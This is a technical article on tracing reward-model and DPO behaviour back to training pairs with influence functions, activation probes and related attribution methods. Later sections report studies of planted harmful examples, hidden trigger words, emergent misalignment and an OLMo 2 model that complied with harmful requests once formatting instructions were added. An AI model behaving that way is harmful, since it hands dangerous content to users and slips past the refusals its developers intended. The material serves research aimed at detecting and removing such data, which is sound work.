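Retraining can show what a slice contributes, but measuring the effect of every pair in a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 extra training runs. An influence function estimates all those effects from one trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fit, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

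### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N preference pairs. If the loss of one pair, i, is given a small extra weight ε, the minimum can shift. The influence function gives the rate at which the minimising parameters change as ε increases from zero.

1. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero: ∇L + ε∇ℓᵢ = 0, where L is the average loss and ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i.
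2. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the rate of change gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Every pair starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing pair i means setting ε to −1/N. That changes the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ / N.

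To connect this change to a behaviour, the auditor picks a target set of test pairs that capture the behaviour, and multiplies by the gradient of the loss on them:

influence of pair i = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Min and colleagues applied the formula to reward models. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on pair i is −(1 − σ(mᵢ)) × dᵢ, where mᵢ is the pair's margin and dᵢ = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected). Substituting this for both gradients gives

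influence of pair i = −(1 − σ(mᵢ)) × ⟨ t, H⁻¹dᵢ ⟩

t = average over the target pairs of (1 − σ(mⱼ)) × dⱼ

- 1 − σ(mᵢ) is the weight the pair gets in training. It is largest for pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way round, so mislabelled pairs tend to have large influences.
- dᵢ is the direction in which training on the pair moves the parameters.
- t is the direction that would lower the loss on the target set, with most of the weight on target pairs the model gets wrong. If the model already gets every target pair right by a wide margin, t is almost zero and there is no error to trace.
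- H⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, because other pairs hold the parameters in place there. It enlarges movement in flat directions, where few pairs do.

With the minus sign at the front, a positive influence means that giving the pair more weight raises the loss on the target set, so removing the pair should lower it. A negative influence means that the pair helps. Some researchers leave out the minus sign, so that high scores mark helpful pairs. An auditor should check which convention a program uses before deleting any pairs.

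The formula also covers DPO if the implicit reward β log(π/π₀) takes the place of r.

### Ten pairs

A simple example is a reward model with one weight, w, that scores each response as w × length. It trains on ten pairs in which one response is a unit longer than the other. The longer response is labelled as better in eight pairs and the shorter one in two. The slope of the average loss is σ(w) − 0.8, which is zero when w = ln 4 = 1.386. The curvature there is σ(w) × (1 − σ(w)) = 0.16.

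The gradient is −0.2 for a pair that favours the longer response and 0.8 for a pair that favours the shorter one. Dividing each gradient by the curvature and by ten gives the predicted effect of removing that pair.

| Pairs removed | Predicted change in w | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| One that favours the longer response | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| One that favours the shorter response | +0.50 | +0.69 |
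| Both that favour the shorter response | +1.0 | Grows without limit |

The influence function predicts the effect of removing a pair well when the pair agrees with the majority, roughly when it is one of the two contrary pairs, and uselessly when both contrary pairs are removed. Once no contrary pairs are left, a larger weight always fits the labels better, so the refitted weight grows without limit.

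Adding the two influences does not correctly predict the effect of removing both contrary pairs, because removing the first changes the influence of the second. The first removal lowers the curvature from 0.16 to 0.099 and doubles the predicted effect of removing the second pair, from 0.5 to 1.0. The sum uses the original curvature for both pairs.

This matters for slices, which may contain thousands of pairs that support one another. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets. The two correlated well, even where the predicted sizes were far off, but the paper also shows theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. An auditor can therefore use summed influences to decide which slice to test first, but not to predict how far a score will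 move.

### A table of slices against skills

The target set determines which behaviour an influence describes, so an auditor can build one target set per skill and compute each preference pair's influence on each set. Adding up the influences within each slice gives a table with slices as rows and skills as columns.

Suppose five of the ten pairs come from public votes, which all favour the longer response. The other five come from experts, who favour the longer response in three pairs and the shorter one in two. One target set contains pairs in which the longer response is better, and the other contains pairs in which the shorter one is better.

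| Slice | Influence on "longer is better" | Influence on "shorter is better" |
|---|---|---|
| Public votes | −1.25 | +5 |
| Experts | +1.25 | −5 |

The votes lower the loss on the first target set and raise it on the second. The predicted change in loss from removing a slice is its entry divided by −10, where 10 is the number of pairs. Removing the votes is predicted to lower the loss on "shorter is better" by 0.5, and refitting without them lowers it by 0.69.

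Each column adds up to zero, as it always does for a fully trained model, because the gradients of all the training pairs cancel at the minimum. The table therefore shows how slices differ from one another, not how much each one taught. If the votes and the experts had each favoured the longer response four times out of five, every entry would be zero. Those zeros would correctly predict that removing either slice leaves the weight unchanged, since the other slice alone would produce the same weight. But they would not show that both slices taught the preference, just as leaving out one of two duplicate slices would not.

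The target pairs need the same care as a slice, because if the better answers in a factuality target set are usually longer, the factuality column will partly measure length.

Adding columns takes little extra compute because most of the compute goes into calculating a gradient for every training pair, and those gradients can be reused for every target set.

### Making the calculation affordable

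The size of the Hessian H is the obstacle. Min and colleagues trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The reward model still had about 42 million trainable parameters, so its Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries.

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces H with the average of vvᵀ over the training examples, where v is an example's gradient, so it needs no second derivatives. It treats each layer separately. It also adds a small constant λ to the diagonal (damping), because the matrix otherwise has no inverse when the model has more parameters than training examples.

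Their own contribution is to swap two operations. Instead of inverting the average matrix, DataInf averages the inverses of the individual matrices, each of which has a simple form:

(vvᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × ( I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) )

Only dot products between gradients remain, so the computation grows linearly with the number of parameters in a layer, rather than with the cube of that number as in exact inversion.

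However, averaging the inverses, as DataInf does, gives a different result from inverting the average. In the ten-pair example, with λ at a tenth of the average squared gradient (the setting that Kwon and colleagues use), the exact inverse is 5.7 and DataInf's version is 14.6. With a single parameter, this multiplies every influence by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking, but with many parameters the distortion can vary by direction and change the ranking. Kwon and colleagues proved that the worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's parameter count, which is why they recommend DataInf for LoRA. On a small language model, they found that DataInf matched exact influences better than two methods that were older or needed less compute. The match generally weakened as the LoRA matrices grew from rank 1 to rank 4, and Min and colleagues used rank 16.

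Storage is another problem, since each gradient takes up 160 MB and 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, flipping the sign of each at random, and adding up the entries within 65,536 equal-sized bins. Using the same shuffle and signs for every pair approximately preserves the dot products. Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB and the whole collection to 24 GB. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11 hours, and computing the influences then took a minute and a half. DataInf without compression took 29 hours and was about equally good at detecting flipped labels.

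*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) uses conjugate gradients to estimate H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and g is the gradient of a target pair. The method solves (H + λI)x = g by improving a guess at x step by step. Each step needs only the product of H and a vector, which a program can compute without forming H itself. The method therefore uses the real second derivatives rather than a substitute, but it must repeat the whole search for every target pair.

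Gradient similarity, the option that needs the least compute, replaces H with the identity matrix. The influence is then the dot product of two gradients, with no correction for curvature.

### Detecting biased labels

Min and colleagues corrupted preference labels to test whether influence functions could find them. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and labelled the longer response as preferred in a random fifth of them, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. In a second dataset of the same size, they flipped 4.17% of labels to favour the more sycophantic response, as rated by two language models. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset.

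The target set for length contained 2,629 held-out pairs whose chosen response was shorter. The target set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs whose chosen response was less sycophantic. A high influence means a training pair makes the reward model worse on the target set. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling flipped pairs from unflipped ones.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
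| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance of the pair's activations from the target set's | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest target pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At equal false-alarm rates, influence also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, an auditor would have to read many pairs to find most of the flipped labels. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the detector has to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of the flagged pairs has a flipped label. To catch the same share of the labels flipped for sycophancy, it has to flag more than half of the dataset. Some of the false alarms may be pairs that the original annotators mislabelled.

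The length test also omits an obvious baseline, which is to flag every pair whose chosen response is longer. This rule would catch every label flipped for length, since those labels now all favour the longer response. In the held-out data, the chosen response is longer in 57% of pairs. If the training data are similar, the rule would have an AUC of about 0.69, well ahead of the other baselines and not far behind influence. The sycophancy result is more useful because a program can't detect sycophancy by counting words.

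The results depend heavily on the choice of target set. When Min and colleagues used held-out pairs whose chosen response was the *longer* one, the AUC for length dropped from 0.800 to 0.202, almost as far below chance as it had been above. The method finds pairs that conflict with the target set, so the auditor has to make sure the target set is right. A target set from HelpSteer2, with different prompts and newer responses, gave an AUC of only 0.620. Size mattered much less, since about 50 target pairs were enough for length and about 100 for sycophancy.

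The researchers then trained a reward model on the original labels and had four people judge the 100 pairs with the highest influence and 100 random pairs. The judges, two of whom were authors, did not know the original labels.

| Pairs judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, highest influence | 55 | 36 | 9 |
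| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence that the method works on real data. Ties were about as common among the flagged pairs as among the random ones, so the flagged pairs weren't just harder to judge. But more than a third of the flagged labels were right, so a developer who reversed every flagged label would introduce many new errors.

As a retraining check, Min and colleagues automatically reversed the 9.84% of labels with the highest influence in the corrupted data. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where the shorter response was better, and fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where the longer one was better. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy was 47% before and 49% after, no better than guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova's much smaller reward models reached about 70% on pairs from the same part of HH-RLHF, so something seems to have gone wrong in Min and colleagues'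 training. Reversing the labels shifted the model's preference about length, but the check doesn't show that it produced a better reward model.

The sycophancy results look better. Reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 56% to 72% on the pairs where the less sycophantic response was better and lowered it from 74% to 68% on the others. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% of a model trained on the uncorrupted labels. The test set has only 321 pairs, so the gain over the model trained on corrupted labels is 19 pairs.

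### Guiding a labeller

Besides helping developers find and fix wrong labels, influence functions might help labellers correct their own habits. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labellers, Alice and Bob. Each scores both responses in a pair by a weighted sum of their HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefers the one with the higher score. Alice, the expert, gives correctness the most weight and marks down verbosity. Bob's weights vary between runs but always reward verbosity, and he agrees with Alice on about 73% of pairs.

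Bob labels 8,218 pairs for training a reward model, and Alice labels 432 pairs for the target set. Influence scores split Bob's pairs into a more helpful half and a more harmful half. A linear classifier then learns which rating differences separate the halves, and its weights become Bob's new strategy.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and about 50 of Alice's labels were enough to achieve this. When the researchers split his pairs by their distance from Alice's instead of by influence, he moved further away from her. But the reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2 points, and the simulation leaves out much of what makes labelling hard. Alice and Bob see identical ratings and disagree only about how much each one counts, whereas real annotators may also disagree about whether an answer is correct. A person also can't adopt a new set of weights as exactly as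 a program can.

### Pruning a dataset by influence

If harmful pairs are easy to find, removing them should improve the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested this on a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, trained on about 8,500 pairs of very short summaries. They used conjugate gradients to compute each training pair's influence on 100 target pairs, removed the pairs with the highest average influence, and retrained the model from scratch.

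Removing the worst 10% of pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all of them. The gain isn't statistically significant, since with 1,000 test pairs each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Removing the same number of pairs at random, or by gradient similarity, did worse.

When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias instead removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked most *helpful*, the reward model's accuracy fell to chance. Removing the top 30% as ranked by the full influence function left it at about 56%. Surprisingly, the curvature correction seemed to help in finding harmful pairs but hurt in finding helpful ones. The researchers speculate that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply. To save computation, they also left out the texts being summarized, so the reward model could judge a summary's style but not its accuracy. The result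 may therefore not carry over to ordinary preference data.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the pairs with the most helpful influences aren't the best to train on. They used DPO, so their results concern policies. They trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and computed each pair's influence by gradient similarity against 3,000 target pairs, with high values meaning helpful. They sorted the training pairs into thirds by influence, continued training on one third at a time, and measured the loss and the margin on 300 test pairs.

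| Training pairs | Loss on test pairs | Average margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle third | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest third | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The pattern in the last row can occur, even though a larger margin normally means a lower loss, if the margins of a few test pairs grow very large while those of many others shrink. The loss on a pair can't fall below zero, so the few pairs with growing margins reduce the total loss by less than the others increase it.

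Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest third overfits to the target set, an imperfect sample of what people prefer. They propose the truncated influence function, which keeps pairs in the middle of the range and discards both ends. Another possible explanation is that the highest third contains pairs that cause unusually big updates, because a plain dot product grows with the length of the training pair's gradient. Dividing each gradient by its length before ranking the pairs would help separate the two explanations.

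Computing exact influences for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with a billion parameters. The researchers therefore built a substitute that takes five minutes and needs no gradients. It combines a pair's implicit reward margin with the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the target set. It keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures. Its selections overlapped with those of the truncated influence function by 70% to 78%.

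With this substitute, Llama-3.1-8B trained by DPO on 64% of UltraFeedback beat its SFT starting point in 84% of comparisons on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The win rate was 78% after training on all the data, 75% after training on a random 64% of the data, and 64% after training on only the discarded pairs. The discarded set was smaller than the others, which may explain part of its lower win rate.

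The selected pairs differed between models but overlapped more within a model family than across families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which don't depend on the model being trained, usually did worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a preference pair depends on the model. One reason to expect this is that the margin, gradients and curvature in the formula all come from the model. A list of harmful pairs computed for one reward model may therefore not apply to another.

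### Doubts about influence estimates

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it and that H has an inverse. All three assumptions hold for the ten-pair example but usually fail for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines the consequences. In earlier experiments, influence estimates for neural networks often disagreed with the results of removing an example and retraining, and some researchers concluded that the estimates were fragile.

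Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to three causes:

- Retraining from a new random start can end at a different solution, whereas an influence function describes small movements around the existing one.
- Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
- Developers usually stop training early, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.

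In their view these aren't errors, because the estimates closely match a different quantity. This quantity, the *proximal Bregman response function*, is the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and predictions close to what they were. For most networks, the approximations themselves introduced errors at least ten times smaller.

In the ten-pair example, a penalty with damping of 0.04 keeps the weight from going to infinity when both contrary pairs are removed. The weight instead rises by 1.29. The damped formula predicts a rise of 0.80, which is still too low.

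This interpretation has become common. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the proximal version as a response to the original's poor performance. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influences to study grammar and describes them as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than a direct prediction of how the model would change if retrained without it.

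According to this reply, influence functions can still rank pairs, but they don't directly estimate how the reward model would change if a developer deleted some pairs and retrained it, which is what the developer most wants to know. Retraining is an imperfect standard too, because removing one example can change the model less than changing the random seed does.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test, using pretraining rather than preference training. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction or fact from the training data of GPT-2-style models and retrained the models. They kept the test cases that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each case were among those removed.

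With the best method, the share was 86% for one construction ("there are few cars"), about half for two others, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a plain keyword search found perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the remaining sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Gradient similarity was always the weakest of the three methods, and K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer more closely, was the most consistent.

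For two of the constructions, the ranking worked only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. Preference data have an advantage here because every target pair already contrasts a better response with a worse one.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most pessimistic results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They used SFT to train chat models on a mix of harmful and benign examples, then prompted the models for harmful responses and checked whether the training example with the largest influence was a harmful one. The table shows how often this was the case for Llama 2.

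| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

When harmful examples were 8% of the data, DataInf did about as well as picking at random. Gradient similarity did far worse than random, so noise alone can't explain the results. A few benign examples with very large gradients may have ranked at the top for almost every prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same length to prevent this.

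Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the failures. Damping can make the inverse of H so similar to the identity matrix that the curvature correction has almost no effect, which would explain why DataInf and gradient similarity often behave alike. Gradients also become unstable as training converges. Finally, they argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour, because harmful and benign fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far while only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size, and two equally large changes can have very different effects on the target loss.

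Min and colleagues got better results, although flipped labels made up an even smaller share of their data. They averaged over many target pairs, which reduces noise, while Li and colleagues traced one response at a time. Min and colleagues also measured the whole ranking instead of only its top entry.

The last column of the table gives results for a simpler method, in which Li and colleagues ignored gradients and looked for training examples whose internal activations resembled those of the test case. It almost always ranked a harmful example first, but with a Mistral model and 8% harmful data, its top matches included only 16% of the harmful examples.

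## Tracing a trained model's behaviour to pairs through its activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They are far smaller than gradients, so an auditor can collect them for a whole dataset in hours. Li and colleagues used activations to match training examples to a test case, which worked almost perfectly with Llama 2 but poorly with Mistral. Their test compared single examples. With a preference pair, subtracting one response's activations from the other's removes much of what the two share, such as the topic.

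In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) built a method on this subtraction and tested it on a policy trained with DPO. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

### From responses to vectors

The method compares a change in the model with the pairs that might have caused it.

1. For a prompt that the model answers differently after DPO, the auditor takes one response from before DPO and one from after. The SFT model, from which DPO started, reads both, and the auditor averages its activations over the tokens of each response. The behaviour vector, b, is the average for the later response minus the average for the earlier one.
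2. The SFT model also reads the two responses in every training pair. The pair vector, d, is the average for the chosen response minus the average for the rejected one.
3. The auditor ranks the pairs by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = ⟨ b, d ⟩ / ( |b| × |d| )

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and the behaviour vector was (1, 0). A pair with vector (3, 0) scores 1, while a pair with vector (3, 4) scores 0.6. Both have an inner product of 3 with the behaviour vector, but the second pair scores lower because its responses also differ in length. The ranking therefore favours pairs whose responses differ mainly in the target behaviour.

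There is some theory behind this. For a reward model that trains only its final layer, the formula from Razin and colleagues implies that one step on a pair widens the gap between the scores of two other responses, A and B, by

step size × (1 − σ(margin)) × ⟨ h(A) − h(B), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

If A is the response after DPO and B is the response before it, the inner product compares the same two differences as the method does. But the method's cosine similarity leaves out the weight 1 − σ(margin), so a pair the model already ranked correctly counts as much as one it got wrong. Xiao and Aranguri also used activations from layer 20, not the final layer, and DPO changes more than one layer. The formula therefore makes the method plausible for a DPO policy, but only retraining can show that it works.

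### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 models from before and after DPO, both of which the Allen Institute for AI had published. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but often complied when the user added an instruction about the length, tone or format of the answer. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than a deliberately poisoned dataset. It may not be unusual, since according to Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, DPO on Dolci and Tulu 3 also made models less robust to some harmful requests.

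The DPO dataset had about 378,000 pairs. For each prompt, language models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The best-graded answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. A grader that gives credit for following instructions may rank a compliant answer above a refusal, which could explain why the labels favoured compliance.

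To isolate the behaviour, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 responses to each request from each model, with and without extra instructions. For 150 requests, the only harmful responses came from the DPO model when it received the extra instructions. They averaged the behaviour vectors for those 150 requests to get the *probe*, the single vector they compared with every pair.

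They first checked the probe by adding it to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests that carried an extra instruction, while its answers to plain harmful requests barely changed. So the probe seems to capture this behaviour rather than a general willingness to do harm.

In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit, crude or mocking request and the rejected response refused. The five lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse, and in at least one of them the chosen response refused a harmless request for sarcastic criticism. Some pairs in the dataset therefore taught compliance and others taught refusal, sometimes for similar requests.

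### What happened after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri changed the dataset in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT model each time. They tested the resulting models on 120 held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the responses were harmful.

| Change to the data | Fall in the rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
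| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

These effects are large, and in the first two cases they came from changing only about 8% of the pairs. Filtering still left more than a third of the harmful responses in place. It had no noticeable effect on maths and instruction-following scores, while swapping lowered the maths score slightly. According to the main text, filtering did not increase refusals of safe prompts, but the appendix reports a slight increase after both filtering and swapping.

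Swapping the labels should reduce the behaviour more than filtering out the pairs, even if every label were right, because filtering only removes a push towards compliance, while swapping also adds a push towards refusal. The researchers take the success of swapping as a sign that many labels were wrong, but the pairs themselves are better evidence of that. Even then, whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants. Some of the top pairs, for example, contain crude comedy, which one developer might allow and another forbid.

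The 84% figure needs more caution. For each of the 20 source models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its chosen responses appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then dropped the four models with the largest shares. They did this with four rankings, each of which picked a different set of models, and 84% is the best of the four results. It came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, several times as many as in the other two interventions. Still, a developer can easily act on this kind of result by leaving a few models out of the pool next time.

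### Comparison with gradients and a judge

The team also ranked the dataset's pairs in two other ways. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of every response from 0 to 100, and the team ranked pairs by the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider instruction following as well did not help. The second used LESS, a method that compares gradients, adapted to the DPO loss. For each of the 150 requests used to build the probe, its target set paired a harmful response, marked as chosen, with a harmless one.

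| Ranking method | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 hours on one H100 chip) |
| Gradients | About $320 (128 hours) |
| Language-model judge | About $500 |

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe reduced the harmful behaviour most. At the smallest intervention size, 3,000 pairs, both the judge and the gradient method reduced it more than the probe did. In this case, a developer who wanted to delete as few pairs as possible would have had reason to prefer either of them.

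The cost of the probe also excludes building it. That took 3.2 million responses, 100 from each of two models to each of two versions of 8,000 requests, and GPT-5-mini scored them all. The judge rated about 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response the scoring alone would cost about $2,100. An auditor could probably manage with fewer responses, but the probe costs a tenth as much as the judge only once it has been built. Its advantage over the gradient method is more secure, because that method used the same 150 requests.

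### Finding behaviours nobody has named

A probe requires someone to have already noticed the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours they had not identified in advance. They randomly sampled user prompts and training pairs, computed a behaviour vector for each prompt and a pair vector for each pair, and measured the similarity of every prompt to every pair. They then used a clustering algorithm to group prompts and pairs with similar patterns of similarity scores.

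Some groups of prompts reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting or wordier greetings. Two other groups contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused but the DPO model answered. One of these matched training pairs whose chosen responses complied. The other matched pairs whose chosen responses refused, which should have taught the model to refuse.

This would have shown an auditor that DPO had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. It would probably not have revealed the role of the extra instructions, because the groups mixed requests with and without them. The researchers first noticed the behaviour in real conversations, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, using one tool to search for unintended responses and another to match them to post-training data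 by their features.

### Attributing a concept instead of a response

An ordinary influence function starts from particular test responses, which contain incidental details. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The influence function traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

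Their alternative starts from a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as malice or sycophancy. The direction can come from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder feature. The strength of the concept in a response is ⟨ v, a ⟩, where a is the response's activation, and the gradient of this quantity replaces the gradient of the test loss:

influence of example i on the concept = −∇⟨ v, a ⟩ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

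As before, H is the Hessian and ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i. With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues omit, a positive value means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept. For the revenge answer, the new formula pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

This calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues showed that two much faster methods are rough approximations of it:

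- Replacing H with the identity matrix, and ignoring how parameter changes alter activations, leaves only the inner product of v with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
- That gradient roughly tracks the difference between the activations for the training response and for the response the model would have written itself. Using this difference in its place gives *projection difference*.
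- Leaving out the model's own response gives the *vector filter*, which is simply ⟨ v, a ⟩ for the training response.

For 1,000 examples, the full calculation took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time needed to estimate the Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

Xiao and Aranguri's method is closely related to projection difference, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. This substitution makes sense for DPO because the loss contrasts the chosen response with the rejected one.

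Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on supervised fine-tuning, not on preference pairs. They used four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. Training on narrow flaws like these can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. After ranking the examples, they removed the most or least influential ones, retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and had a language model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

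On all four datasets, Concept Influence shifted the ratings more predictably than ordinary influence functions. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training only on the examples ranked most influential gave about 10. The fast methods did well on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. They did much worse on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples. A wrong sum looks little like a malicious answer, even if training on wrong sums can lead to malicious answers. Results also varied by trait, and projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data.

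The vector filter did best in a test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score but an evil score of 0.8. Some of this reduction may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. All the evil scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 100.

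### Representation gradients and simulated retraining

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced representation gradient tracing to address the failures of influence functions that they had reported a year earlier. The method represents each example as two vectors joined end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which gives the direction in which the model's internal state would have to move to start that response. The influence score between two examples is the cosine similarity of their joined vectors.

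The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 benign ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. For each harmful answer from the resulting model, the method scored the training examples. On average, 99.6% of the 100 highest-scoring examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for an ordinary influence function. The method also found planted false facts and examples with a hidden trigger word. It took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the influence function.

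These results are impressive, but they measure how well the method recognises planted examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not remove the examples and retrain. Planted examples are also probably more alike than the pairs behind a naturally occurring behaviour. For instance, every example with the trigger began with the same two letters, so a text search would find them. The experiments also used SFT, so applying the method to preference pairs would require a way to include the rejected response.

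In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to simulate retraining. They assign each training example to several random subsets and learn a small adjustment for each subset. The adjustment uses the model's activations to shift its predictions, as if the model had trained further on that subset. To trace a response, they apply the adjustments one at a time, record how each changes the loss on that response, and solve for the individual examples that best explain the changes. They assume that only a few examples matter, which lets them estimate millions of influences from about a thousand subsets.

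Dagli and colleagues evaluate an attribution method by correlating its predictions with the actual losses of models trained on different subsets. For pretraining, STRIDE had the highest correlations of the methods compared, but at 0.16 to 0.18 they leave most of the variation in the losses unexplained. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, STRIDE took 10 hours, compared with an estimated 116 for AirRep, its closest rival. AirRep did better on SafeRLHF, the safety dataset in the comparison, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.40 for STRIDE, though both figures are based on only five subsets. The SafeRLHF experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and Dagli and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

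### Choosing a method

A language-model judge is the natural first choice when the behaviour is easy to describe and visible in a single response, as with refusals, insults and dangerous instructions. The judge needs no access to the model's weights, a person can check its ratings by reading the responses, and it outperformed the probe at the smallest intervention size in the OLMo 2 case. But its ratings don't measure how the text affects a particular model.

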